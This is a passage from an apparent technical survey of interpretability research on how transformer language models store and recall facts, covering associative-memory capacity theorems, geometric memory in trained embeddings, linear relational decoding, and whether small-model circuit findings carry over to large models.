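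Another theorem covers a layer that stores the facts in its feed-forward weights instead. Its attention only adds the subject's vector to the relation's, and the non-linear feed-forward layer returns the answer stored for that sum. The feed-forward layer needs a number of weights proportional to SR, up to logarithmic factors. The attention-only version achieves the same rate when there are at least as many relations as answers per relation. In both versions, the combined inner dimension of the heads must be at least about S + R, because the heads have to recognise every subject and relation.

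To test this, the researchers trained one-layer transformers of many shapes and searched for the largest set of random facts that each model could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The size of this set grew linearly with the total number of parameters. For a fixed set of 1,024 facts, a model could make up for having fewer feed-forward weights by having more attention weights, provided that its attention layer was large enough to find the subject and the relation. Models with the same capacity can therefore store their facts in different parts of the network.

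The result also depends on when in training it is measured. In a simplified model with 16 subjects, four relations and eight answers per relation, training passed through a stage in which the model used only the relation. At such a stage, a model given a question about the capital of France outputs the capital of a random country. The loss had already fallen from ln 32 to ln 8, a drop of 40%, although the model had not yet stored any individual fact. A test that counts correct answers would show far less progress than the loss does.

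### Limited data and long sequences

The theorems about the one-layer transformer prove that suitable weights exist. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) ask how many weights a model needs for gradient descent to find such a solution from a limited number of examples. In their task, the model must find the one marked token in a sequence of L random tokens and return the label paired with it. Each of the V possible tokens has a label, so the model has V pairs to store. The embeddings are random and overlap.

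They analyse three gradient steps on N sequences. For a model without a feed-forward layer, the number of weights in the value matrix has to be at least about

d² ≈ max(V, V^(2/3) L^(8/3) / N^(4/3))

When sequences are short, the first quantity is larger, and the model needs weights only in proportion to the number of pairs. The second quantity is larger for long sequences. While attention is still uniform, the marked token makes up only 1/L of the value matrix's input, so interference from the other tokens can hide the signal the model needs to learn where to attend. More data and wider embeddings both reduce this interference, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

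| Sequence length | Training sequences | Predicted growth in weights | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to V | V log V | V² | V^2.02 |
| Proportional to V | V^1.5 | V^1.32 | V^1.42 |

Storing twice as many pairs takes about four times as many weights with the smaller dataset and about 2.7 times as many with the larger one. The measured exponents agree well with the theory, but Vural and colleagues derived them from the smallest widths at which accuracy reached 10 to 15%, far below reliable recall.

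Longer training removes some of the penalty. When the researchers trained the same kind of model with Adam for 16 epochs, the number of weights it needed was again nearly proportional to V, even with long sequences. They also prove that the trade-off between data and width is partly unavoidable for methods that learn from noisy versions of the model's initial attention outputs. A language model that stores fewer facts than its size allows may therefore have been trained on too little data, or on facts surrounded by too much irrelevant text.

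### Feed-forward layers with uneven embeddings

A storage guarantee that holds "up to logarithmic factors" can still be far from the optimum. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) report in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* that the guarantee for the feed-forward construction in "Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories" falls short of the optimum by a factor of up to about (log F)¹¹, where F is the number of facts. For 10,000 facts, that is about 40 billion if the logarithm is natural. The construction does much better in practice than the proof guarantees, but Dugan and colleagues built feed-forward layers by hand that stored the same facts with 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than it needed.

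They also dropped the assumption that embeddings point evenly in all directions, which is not true of real language models. With uneven embeddings, returning the stored output vector can select the wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer has the unit vector e and another answer has 2e. A layer that returns e gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the other a score of 2, so the model selects the other. To select the correct answer, the layer has to return −e, which gives scores of −1 and −2.

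Dugan and colleagues define the decodability of a set of output vectors as how clearly the best possible output separates an answer from its closest alternative, measured for the answer that is hardest to separate. Decodability explained over 97% of the variation in the layer size needed, for both hand-built and trained layers. The largest overlap between any two output vectors explained only about 44% for the hand-built layers and 10% for the trained ones. Measuring angles between vectors, as Wang and colleagues did in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, may therefore reveal little about how much a layer can store.

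Several of the same researchers went on to study how such a layer works inside a transformer. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), they point out that attention delivers a slightly wrong input to the feed-forward layer, because it never ignores the irrelevant tokens completely. The layer must therefore score the right answer above the others by a safe margin. In their construction with F facts, width d and m hidden neurons, and with evenly spread embeddings, the smallest margin is at least

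1 − C √(F log F / (md))

for some constant C. This has the same form as the limit for a single matrix, with md in place of d². The number of facts can grow in proportion to W/log W, where W is the number of parameters, which is the best possible rate. Uneven embeddings multiply the terms by factors that measure how tightly the inputs and outputs cluster, and the resulting formula predicted measured margins closely (R² of at least 0.95).

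To test the effect of noise, Garcia and colleagues trained an attention layer, froze it and inserted separately trained feed-forward layers of increasing width. A feed-forward layer could recall every fact from clean inputs as soon as its smallest margin was positive, but the whole block became accurate only at larger widths. So a transformer can't retrieve all the facts stored in a feed-forward layer that was filled to its limit on its own.

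Dugan and colleagues could also replace all the facts in these one-layer models at once by swapping in another feed-forward layer, which they report raised the loss on other tokens by only about 3%. The swap works because they set up that layer to store the facts, whereas a pretrained model may recall a fact through several layers. Garcia and colleagues' analysis doesn't yet cover pretrained models.

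### Why the same law fits other kinds of memory

The evidence from larger models concerns how storage grows with size. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models of different sizes on synthetic facts and found that the number of facts stored grew almost linearly with the number of parameters. Dugan et al. cite this study, Zucchet et al. (2025) and Morris et al. (2025), and conclude that trained language models consistently store facts at the optimal rate. "Optimal" here describes the rate of growth and doesn't specify the constant factor.

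Comparing constants would be a stricter test, but it requires a common unit. Choosing one of eight answers takes 3 bits, while choosing one of 50,000 takes 15.6. A model that stores a fixed number of bits per parameter could therefore appear to hold five times as many facts when tested with eight possible answers as with 50,000. For the single matrix with n distinct outputs, each pair takes about log₂ n bits, so the limit of 2n ln n = d² is about 0.72 bits per weight. The plain sum stores a quarter of that.

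The growth rate alone cannot identify a mechanism. If N facts each have M possible answers, there are M^N possible sets of facts. A store of B bits can be in only 2^B different states, so it needs

B ≥ N log₂ M

If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to N log₂ M. The size of any store that wastes at most a fixed share of its bits grows in proportion to N log₂ M, including that of a plain table of answers in a computer file.

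The laws for rare facts are also not specific to weight matrices. "Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories" proves that when the frequency of the x-th most common fact is proportional to x^(−α), no learner with B bits of memory can reduce its loss faster than B^(−(α−1)). Storing only the most frequent facts achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. The data term found by Cabannes and colleagues also matches an earlier model by Hutter, which has no matrix and uses unlimited memory to remember every pair it has seen.

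Nor does it help that someone can write a feed-forward layer as an associative memory. That is possible for any matrix, whatever it has learned, and Garcia and colleagues prove much the same for feed-forward layers. Almost any such layer is exactly equal to a sum over examples, each pairing an input with the output that the layer gives for it. (The examples have to be varied enough to cover all the layer's hidden neurons.)

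Testing facts that share answers would separate the possibilities better. If 10,000 facts have only five possible answers between them, each fact takes 2.3 bits instead of the 13.3 it takes when every answer is different, so an ideal store could hold more facts. A linear matrix with random embeddings would hold far fewer, about d instead of nearly d². A feed-forward layer can avoid this limit through its non-linear step, so the test could detect only a linear memory that works alone.

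## Do trained embeddings hold the facts instead of the weight matrices?

Most theoretical limits on what a small transformer can store assume that its embeddings stay fixed at random values. If training can change the embeddings, it can put the facts about a subject into that subject's embedding. The feed-forward layer then only has to pick out the right fact. Researchers call this geometric memory, because the facts lie in the arrangement of the embeddings.

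The two-layer model of Bietti and colleagues still passed the recall probes with trained embeddings. But it had only 65 characters to embed and a few thousand associations to store, so it could probably store them easily with near-orthogonal embeddings. Small models with more facts to store, or with facts that depend on each other, arrange their embeddings very differently. In pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a subject's vector also reveals many of the subject's attributes, but more clearly after several layers have added to the vector than at the start.

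### Connections that the training data never states

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast two ways for a model to store which items belong together. Write Φ(u) for the embedding of item u. The score that links u to v is then

Associative memory: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

Geometric memory: Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

A geometric memory has no W to store the pairs, so linked items need similar embeddings. Similarity then spreads beyond the pairs in the training data, as a small example shows. Suppose the data consist of the connections between neighbours in a chain of seven nodes, with a root in the middle, and each node's embedding is a single number:

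| Node | a₃ | a₂ | a₁ | root | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

These numbers, which graph theorists call the Fiedler vector, change as gradually as possible from neighbour to neighbour. The score for a₃ and a₁ is 0.97 × 0.43, or about 0.42, while the score for a₃ and b₁ is −0.42. One multiplication is therefore enough to tell that a₃ and a₁ are on the same side of the root, although they never appear together in the data. In an associative memory with orthonormal embeddings, both scores are zero because W stores only direct connections. To get from a₃ to a₁, the model would have to look up a₂ first.

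The main task of Noroozizadeh and colleagues uses a much larger graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead away from one root. They trained a mid-sized transformer from scratch on pairs of connected nodes. For 75% of the paths, they also trained it to name the first node after the root when given the node at the far end, then tested it on the remaining paths. Accuracy was as high as 100% on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes.

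Doing this by lookup takes up to ten steps in a row, and a partly correct chain gives no better answers than a random one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the chain should therefore be extremely hard to learn by gradient descent, and models with frozen embeddings did fail. In the successful models, the embedding of an end node was closer to that of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths. A weaker version of this pattern appeared even in a model trained only on connected pairs, so training on the path questions can't be the only cause.

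It isn't clear why training prefers this arrangement. On small graphs, a model with frozen embeddings could store all the connections in one matrix within two gradient steps, while the geometric arrangement took a hundred or more. For some graphs, a lookup also needs at most about twice as much storage as the geometric arrangement. Noroozizadeh and colleagues think the arrangement arises because training tends to favour slowly varying patterns like the one in the table. However, they analysed this tendency in a model with nothing between its embedding and unembedding, which has nowhere to store an ordinary lookup. It is still not known how the two kinds of memory compete in a deeper model.

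The arrangement was clearly visible only when the model used the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, whereas Bietti and colleagues gave each character separate input and output vectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the associative account is enough to explain how transformers handle unrelated facts, but they think the geometric account is needed when facts depend on each other, as connections in a graph do.

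### Two facts in one embedding

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show that trained embeddings can take over even when the facts are random. Their setting has N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs every subject with a different attribute, and all relations use the same set of N attributes. They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every question with embeddings of width

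d = 6R log₂ N + 1

and a feed-forward layer whose width grows only in proportion to R log N. With frozen random embeddings, by contrast, the attention or feed-forward weights have to grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts, NR.

In the proof, each attribute has a code of 6 log₂ N entries, all of them 1 or −1. The embedding of a subject is the codes of its attributes, one after another, followed by a zero. The embedding of a relation is all zeros except for the relation's number at the end. Here is a version with two relations and codes of only three entries:

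| Vector | Block 1 (capital) | Block 2 (currency) | Relation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 1, −1, 1 (code of "Paris") | −1, −1, 1 (code of "euro") | 0 |
| "capital" | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 1 |

Attention adds the two embeddings. The feed-forward layer then has to keep the block whose number matches the relation number j and delete the other. For each block ℓ, with content c_ℓ, it computes

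[c_ℓ − 2|j − ℓ|]₊ − [−c_ℓ − 2|j − ℓ|]₊

where [ ]₊ sets negative entries to zero. For block 1, the subtracted amount is zero, and the formula returns the block unchanged. For block 2, the layer subtracts 2 from entries that are at most 1, so everything inside the brackets is negative and the result is zero. The sum over both blocks is 1, −1, 1, the code of "Paris". "Paris" scores 3 and "euro" scores 1. If the relation number is 2, the same weights return the code of "euro".

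The feed-forward layer contains nothing about France, Paris or the euro, and it would work just as well for any other country. To make the model name a different capital for France, one would have to edit the embedding of "France".

Mathematically, the subject's embedding is a sum of its attribute codes, each placed in its own block by a different matrix:

s = Σᵣ Pᵣ cᵣ

Here cᵣ is the code of the subject's attribute for relation r, and Pᵣ is the matrix that places it. A trained model doesn't need separate blocks, because its matrices can spread each attribute over all the coordinates as long as the feed-forward layer can still separate the attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version without a feed-forward layer, in which each relation has an attention head that copies that relation's block. So different components can select the fact, but it is stored in the embedding either way.

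### What changes when the embeddings can be trained

The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether gradient descent finds similar weights. In the control runs, they froze the input embeddings at random values and trained everything else, including the output vectors.

With trained embeddings, a width of 128 was enough to memorise all the facts for up to 16 relations, but with frozen embeddings, 16 relations required a width of 512. The feed-forward layer grows with the square of the width, so it had about 131,000 weights at width 128 and 2.1 million at width 512. Sixteen relations make 65,536 facts, or roughly 700,000 bits. To hold them all, the smaller feed-forward layer would have to store more than five bits per weight, compared with the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and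 Li measured in trained language models.

The required embedding width also grew more slowly with the number of subjects when the embeddings were trained. Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the number of relations at eight and increased the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. With trained embeddings, the smallest width that gave 95% accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theory predicts. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly with the square root of that number when the feed-forward layer widened along with the embeddings, and in direct proportion when that layer's hidden width stayed at 64. In both frozen cases, the number of feed-forward weights had to grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

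The researchers then looked for the attributes inside the embeddings. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from subject embeddings to attribute vectors and tested it on other subjects. The map was almost always right for trained embeddings and no better than chance for frozen ones. Because the facts were random, one subject's attributes gave no information about another's, so the trained embeddings must have contained the attributes.

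Two interventions tested whether the model uses the attributes encoded in its subject embeddings. In the first, the researchers changed one attribute in a subject's embedding, and the model gave the new answer for that relation while mostly keeping its answers for the others. In the second, they drew a new set of random facts and calculated new subject embeddings to match, without changing any other weight. The model got a substantial share of the new facts right, so its feed-forward layer can't have been just a list of the old ones.

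The same test failed in models with frozen embeddings, but it would have failed there whatever the feed-forward layer did. The researchers calculated the new embeddings from the fitted linear maps, which hadn't worked in those models, so the new embeddings were essentially random.

The models' mistakes provide further evidence. If an embedding is too narrow, its attributes have to share dimensions, and the feed-forward layer can't separate them cleanly. The theory predicts that a model will then give answers such as "euro" for the capital of France, which is an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation. It also predicts confusion between subjects, or between attributes, that have similar embeddings. With 16 relations and embedding widths of 24, 32 and 48, 84% to 89% of the errors were of these kinds, and nearly all of them named another attribute of the right subject.

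| Embeddings | Width | Accuracy | Errors that name another attribute of the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Trained | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

If wrong answers were random, only 0.4% of them would name another attribute of the same subject. Even the frozen models made this error far more often, so such errors alone aren't evidence of geometric memory. The two kinds of model differ in how often they make this error at similar accuracy.

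Questions that chain several relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", show a limit of storing facts in embeddings. To answer them in one step, the embedding of x would have to contain the answer to every possible chain, and 16 relations form 65,536 chains of length four. Models with trained embeddings became much less accurate as the chains grew longer and the relations more numerous, unless they were trained to write out the intermediate answers. With intermediate answers, they were almost perfect even on four-step chains with 16 relations. The success on ten-step paths in the graph task doesn't necessarily contradict this, because nodes on the same path can share most of their embedding, while random facts have no such regularity.

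### Subject vectors in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer model with 7.3 million parameters on simple sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. It memorised nearly all of them. A linear map predicted the first token of the right answer in 71% of held-out cases from the subject's embeddings, but in only 52% from the vectors after the layer. So in this small model, the facts were easier to read from the embeddings than from the layer's output.

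They then applied the same idea to five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (two Qwen models, two Llama models and Phi-4). At each layer, they trained a linear map to predict the output vector of the answer's first token from the subject's vector. They scored the maps by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right token ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. For facts about people, the average over the models was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer.

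Ravfogel and colleagues place the best layer roughly 50–80% of the way through the network, but their detailed results vary more widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer for programming languages was only a quarter of the way through, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the last layer was best for every category.

A language model had compiled these facts, so the researchers repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a database of facts. They used three of the models, with 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and only facts that each model could recall. The right token ranked first in 53–55% of cases, whereas always choosing the most common answer would have been right in 14–18%. The best layer in each model was about three quarters of the way through the network.

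These results are weaker evidence than those for random facts, because a real name often indicates something about the person. A map trained on many Italian names paired with "Italian" can predict the language of another person with an Italian name, even if the model has stored nothing about that person. This may explain part of the score at the embeddings. Neither testing on new subjects nor comparing with the most common answer rules it out.

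### From the subject to the answer

Earlier work avoided this problem by taking the linear map from the model itself. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how GPT-J (6 billion parameters) gets from a subject such as "Miles Davis" to an answer such as "trumpet". They approximated everything the model does between the subject's vector s, at some middle layer, and the final vector o by

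o ≈ βWs + b

W measures how the final vector responds to small changes in s, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The number β corrects for changes that would otherwise be too small. If the formula gives the same answer as the full model for new subjects, the steps in between are close to linear for that relation.

The formula agreed with GPT-J more than 60% of the time for almost half of the 47 relations tested. For companies and their chief executives, it never agreed more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. So recalling some facts seems to require a non-linear step after the subject's vector, such as selection by a feed-forward layer, or a more complicated process over several layers.

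Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the formula to change the answer from o to o′, adding W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the subject's vector (with an approximate inverse). For many relations, this worked about as well as replacing the whole vector with that of another subject with the desired attribute. The evidence is therefore more than correlational, at least in GPT-J, because changing what a linear map extracts from the subject's vector also changes the answer.

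The subject's vector can even contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. When prompts included false statements, for example by saying twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J ranked the true answer first in only 2% of cases. The linear formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54%.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) finds that a linear map works better for a relation when its subjects and answers often appear together in the pretraining data. This doesn't favour either account of memory, because an associative memory would also store frequent pairs more strongly, at least early in training.

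Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a better predictor of the linear formula's success in OLMo-3-7B. In that model, the formula agreed with the full model 87.5% of the time for capitals but only 7.5% for people's fathers. The researchers measured how prominent each answer was when the model saw only the subject's name in a neutral prompt, "{} is known for". Across 28 relations, this prominence had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the formula's success, compared with 0.46 for the number of documents that mention both subject and answer. In seven models with 6 to 27 billion parameters, the correlation with prominence ranged from 0.43 to 0.74.

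So whether a relation looks linear may depend largely on how strongly the subject's vector encodes the relation's answers. We would expect this if the vector were a sum of attributes from which the relation selects. However, a correlation across relations doesn't show that the linear formula uses the same information that the neutral prompt brings out.

Rohweder and colleagues also point out a flaw in the scoring of these tests. All the studies of linear maps in pretrained models described here, including the one by Ravfogel and colleagues, check only the first token of the answer. When OLMo-3-7B was asked where people studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A linear map can match that token without any information about which university the person attended.

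### Where the subject's vector gets its facts

In a one-layer model with one token per subject, the subject's vector starts as a row of the embedding table, so the facts about the subject have to be in that row. In a large model, a name that spans several tokens, such as "Eiffel Tower", has no row of its own, so earlier layers must combine its tokens.

The results from pretrained models fit this. When Hernandez and colleagues applied their linear formula to GPT-J's raw embeddings, it agreed with the model far less often than when they applied it at the middle layers. In the five models that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, attributes also became easier to read as the vectors passed through the layers. Processing in those layers adds facts to the subject's vector, and earlier experiments suggest that the feed-forward layers do this.

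Rohweder and colleagues write that in pretrained models the associative and geometric accounts "need not compete". Early and middle layers could use associative lookup to find a subject's attributes and add them to its vector, producing the kind of sum that the geometric account describes. Reading "Paris" from the vector for "Eiffel Tower" with a linear map doesn't show whether lookup or some other process built the vector. Noroozizadeh and colleagues likewise say that it's unclear how to separate the two kinds of memory in a network with many layers.

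Even in the one-layer model, trained embeddings don't reduce the total number of parameters needed to store the facts. The width grows only with log N, but the embedding table has N rows. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the construction in the proof has a width of 1,153, so the table holds about 4.7 million numbers for 65,536 facts, or 72 per fact. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total parameter count is similar to that of the associative solution. Trained embeddings do save computation, because the model reads only one row of the table for each token but uses all the feed-forward weights for every token.

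The embedding table is itself a matrix that returns a stored vector. If h_x is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of subject x, and s_x is the embedding of x, the table is

E = Σₓ sₓ hₓᵀ

This is a sum of outer products with perfectly orthogonal inputs, though Bietti and colleagues left out the embedding and unembedding. The two accounts therefore differ on which matrix stores the facts and in what form. In a geometric memory, a researcher who probed the feed-forward layer for a link between "France" and "Paris" would find none, because the link is in the embedding of "France".

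### Models with built-in lookup tables

Some newer models have separate tables for this kind of storage. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a module that adds trained vectors for short sequences of tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues cite it as an example of an architecture motivated by how little computation lookups need. According to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), the module operates at certain layers, such as the 2nd and 15th of 36. It converts the most recent two or three tokens into positions in a large table, fetches the vectors stored there, adjusts them to the model's width and passes them on just before the attention block.

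Unlike an ordinary embedding table, this one can provide a single vector for "Eiffel Tower", so earlier layers don't have to combine the name's tokens first. In the largest version, Engram-40B, the tables hold 18.5 billion of the 39.5 billion parameters. On RULER, a test of long-context tasks, Engram-27B was also more accurate than a comparable model without the module after pretraining with the same amount of computation. But the design fixes only where the lookup happens. Training determines what each table entry contains, and the feed-forward layers can still store facts.

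## What evidence would justify carrying a small-model finding over to a large one?

No two trained models have the same weights, so a small-model finding can carry over only in some respects. The two-layer model of Bietti and colleagues suggests that large models contain induction heads and that the key-query matrices of those heads match tokens with relabelled copies of themselves. A large model could have induction heads without storing these token-copy pairs in their key-query matrices, so the two claims need different evidence.

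### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott found that previous-token heads in Pythia form at a predictable time but not in a predictable place, and he treats this as one case of a wider problem. A researcher studies a model with a particular architecture, random starting weights and training data, and wants to draw conclusions about others. Even models with the same architecture offer no natural way to match components, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Biologists face a similar problem with nervous systems, and match cells by properties such as gene expression, activity or connections. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence for language models. Here they are, applied to induction heads:

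| Kind | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job a component does | Models of every tested size have heads that copy what followed the current token earlier |
| Developmental | When the component appears in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Its layer, or its relative depth | The heads are about halfway through the network |
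| Relational | How it interacts with other components | The heads use the output of previous-token heads in earlier layers |
| Configurational | The arrangement of its weights or activations | The heads' key-query matrices pair each token with a relabelled copy of itself |

Trott's example of a configurational claim is that heads with a certain function always occupy the same region of weight space. Models of different widths don't share a weight space, so a claim about associative memories has to refer to each model's own vectors, as in the last row.

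He considers induction heads promising candidates for generalisation because their function is defined in terms of tokens and helps predict the next one. He also cites evidence that they match across models in function, development, position and relations. He does not list configurational correspondence, which is the kind claimed in the associative-memory account.

Trott responds to the objection that some researchers may only want to describe individual models, and so don't need their findings to generalise. He replies that the field does look for universal circuits, and quotes Olah and colleagues on the alternative, which is to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". He also says that even if automated tools could analyse every new model from scratch, researchers would need a theory to describe how the results agree and differ.

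Another objection is that Trott's case study was too easy, since it compared simple heads within one model family. Trott presents it as a lower bound, because findings that didn't generalise even there would be unlikely to generalise elsewhere. But success in an easy case is weak evidence of success in harder ones, such as factual recall.

Trott thinks a match in function is probably the only strictly necessary correspondence, but that the other correspondences increase confidence that two circuits are the same. For the outer-product claim, though, a match in function isn't enough. Trott also acknowledges that few developers release several seeds or training checkpoints, and that the models they do release aren't a representative sample. He suggests starting with families such as Pythia and OLMo 2.

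### From the same behaviour to the same weights

Kinds of evidence also differ in which rival explanations they rule out. The table below lists them from weaker to stronger, along with the largest model for which the studies discussed here provide each kind.

| Evidence | Rival explanation it excludes | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | The large model doesn't do the small model's task | 13 billion parameters, for repeated random tokens (Olsson and colleagues) |
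| Same component statistics | No component attends or writes in the predicted way | 13 billion, for induction heads (Olsson and colleagues) |
| Same effect under intervention | A component shows the pattern, but the model doesn't use it | About 8 billion for induction heads (Feucht and colleagues), 70 billion for a multiple-choice circuit |
| Weights that match a predicted matrix | Different weights produce the same effect | Two-layer models, for a full list of pairs (Bietti and colleagues) |
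| A quantitative prediction made in advance | Researchers adjusted the account to fit the larger model | One-layer models, for the number of weights a memory needs (Vural and colleagues) |

Behavioural tests need only a model's outputs, so researchers can run them on models of any size. Weight tests need the weights themselves and a list of pairs to look for, which explains much of the drop in model size between the third and fourth rows.

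Editing facts in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) belongs in the third row, because a successful edit doesn't show what the matrix stored before. The eigenvalue test on small attention-only language models comes closer to the fourth row but doesn't check each pair.

Weaker kinds of evidence are still needed alongside stronger ones. A matrix may store exactly the predicted pairs while the next layer removes its output, so researchers who find a match in the weights still need an intervention to show that the model uses it. An advance prediction is also more valuable when it could easily fail. For example, predicting that a specific matrix will rank the right token first, out of 50,000, for at least half of all tokens is a stronger test than predicting that a larger model will have induction heads.

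### Networks that share a method but not its details

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested how much small networks trained on the same task have in common. The tasks came from group theory, which studies operations that can be combined, such as adding hours on a clock or reordering five items. The network receives two operations, a and b, and has to output their combination, ab.

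The researchers found that the networks turn each element into a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

The score of a possible answer c is then the sum of the diagonal of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. This sum is largest when c = ab.

On a 12-hour clock, ρ(k) can be a rotation by 30k degrees. The score of c is then 2cos(30(a + b − c)°), so for 9 + 5, the right answer c = 2 gets a score of 2 and the wrong answer c = 3 gets 1.73. A rotation by 150k degrees also works, and c = 2 still gets 2, but c = 3 gets −1.73. Two networks could therefore use the same method and give the same answers while their weights and some of their scores differ.

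A representation of a group is a set of matrices that multiply the same way the group's elements combine, and every finite group has a fixed list of basic representations. In a network trained on the 120 ways of reordering five items, two of these basic representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Using only that part of the logits reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the main product term from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

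Chughtai and colleagues then examined seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds each. All the networks used this method, but which representations they learned, how many, and in what order varied with the seed. Transformers used fewer representations than the simpler networks, although they had more parameters. The researchers had expected networks to learn simpler representations, but found only a rough tendency to do so.

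They call this evidence for weak universality, meaning that models share underlying principles, and against strong universality, meaning that models use the same features and circuits. If the same holds for language models, a test that took exact vectors from a small model would fail in a large one even if both were associative memories. Researchers would first have to find the large model's own vectors.

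That freedom makes a false match easier, because a researcher who can choose the vectors for each model can fit more models. In the group tasks, mathematics limited the choice to a known list, but no such list exists for facts about the world. Chughtai and colleagues didn't test larger models on practical tasks.

### Circuits in models with billions of parameters

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum and colleagues, 2023) tested the tools of small-model research on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The task was to give the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and related methods worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and feed-forward layers that promoted the right letter.

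The researchers then tried to explain what some of the heads represent. On ordinary questions, the heads seemed to use an answer's place in the list, such as "third item". When the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation covered only part of the heads' behaviour. The study shows that methods for finding components can scale, but an explanation that fits one set of prompts may fail on a slightly different set. Lieberum and colleagues looked for the circuit in Chinchilla itself, so their study doesn't test whether a circuit found in a small model carries over to a large one.

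In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more interpretable substitute for its feed-forward layers, in which most features are inactive on any given text. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features influence each other and the answer. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The mechanisms they describe in detail come from these successful cases, which don't show how the model handles a typical prompt.

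Attribution graphs are also poorly suited to testing the outer-product claim. They take the attention patterns as given, so they don't show what the key-query matrices store. Because the substitute layers have a different form from the originals, they can also perform computations that the original weights don't.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition avoids a substitute by splitting the model's own weights into simpler parts. In its recent versions, each matrix becomes a sum of outer products:

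W ≈ Σ_c v_c u_cᵀ

Each piece takes the input's component along the direction u_c and produces an output along the direction v_c. Any matrix can be split into such pieces in countless ways, so the method searches for a split in which only a few pieces are needed for each input.

The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced both problems, which let them decompose slightly larger models and better recover known mechanisms in toy models.

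*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. A separate network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then turn down the unimportant pieces, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do the most damage, and train the pieces so that the model's predictions change little.

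These combinations must vary because the effects of two pieces can cancel. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one changes it by 5, so both count as important. The rule also excludes a decomposition with one made-up piece per training example, which would reproduce the model's outputs without describing its mechanisms.

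A memory can be spread over several heads and still appear as one piece, because the method decomposes the matrices of all heads in a layer together. With c′ for pieces of the key matrix and c for pieces of the query matrix, the attention score (before the effect of position) is

Σ_{c′,c} (u_c′ᵀ x_s)(v_c′ᵀ v_c)(u_cᵀ x_t)

where each head uses its own part of the v vectors. This has the same form as the small-model memory, with v_c′ᵀv_c as the strength of the association between two directions.

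Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active pieces, and about 205 of them mattered for any one token. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together produced attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing their joint contribution eliminated that attention in all of those heads.

Small-model theory gives a reason why a single pair of pieces could be enough. With relative positions, the previous-token matrix pairs every token with the same vector, r₋₁, so the whole sum collapses into one outer product:

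Σₖ r₋₁ eₖᵀ = r₋₁ (Σₖ eₖ)ᵀ

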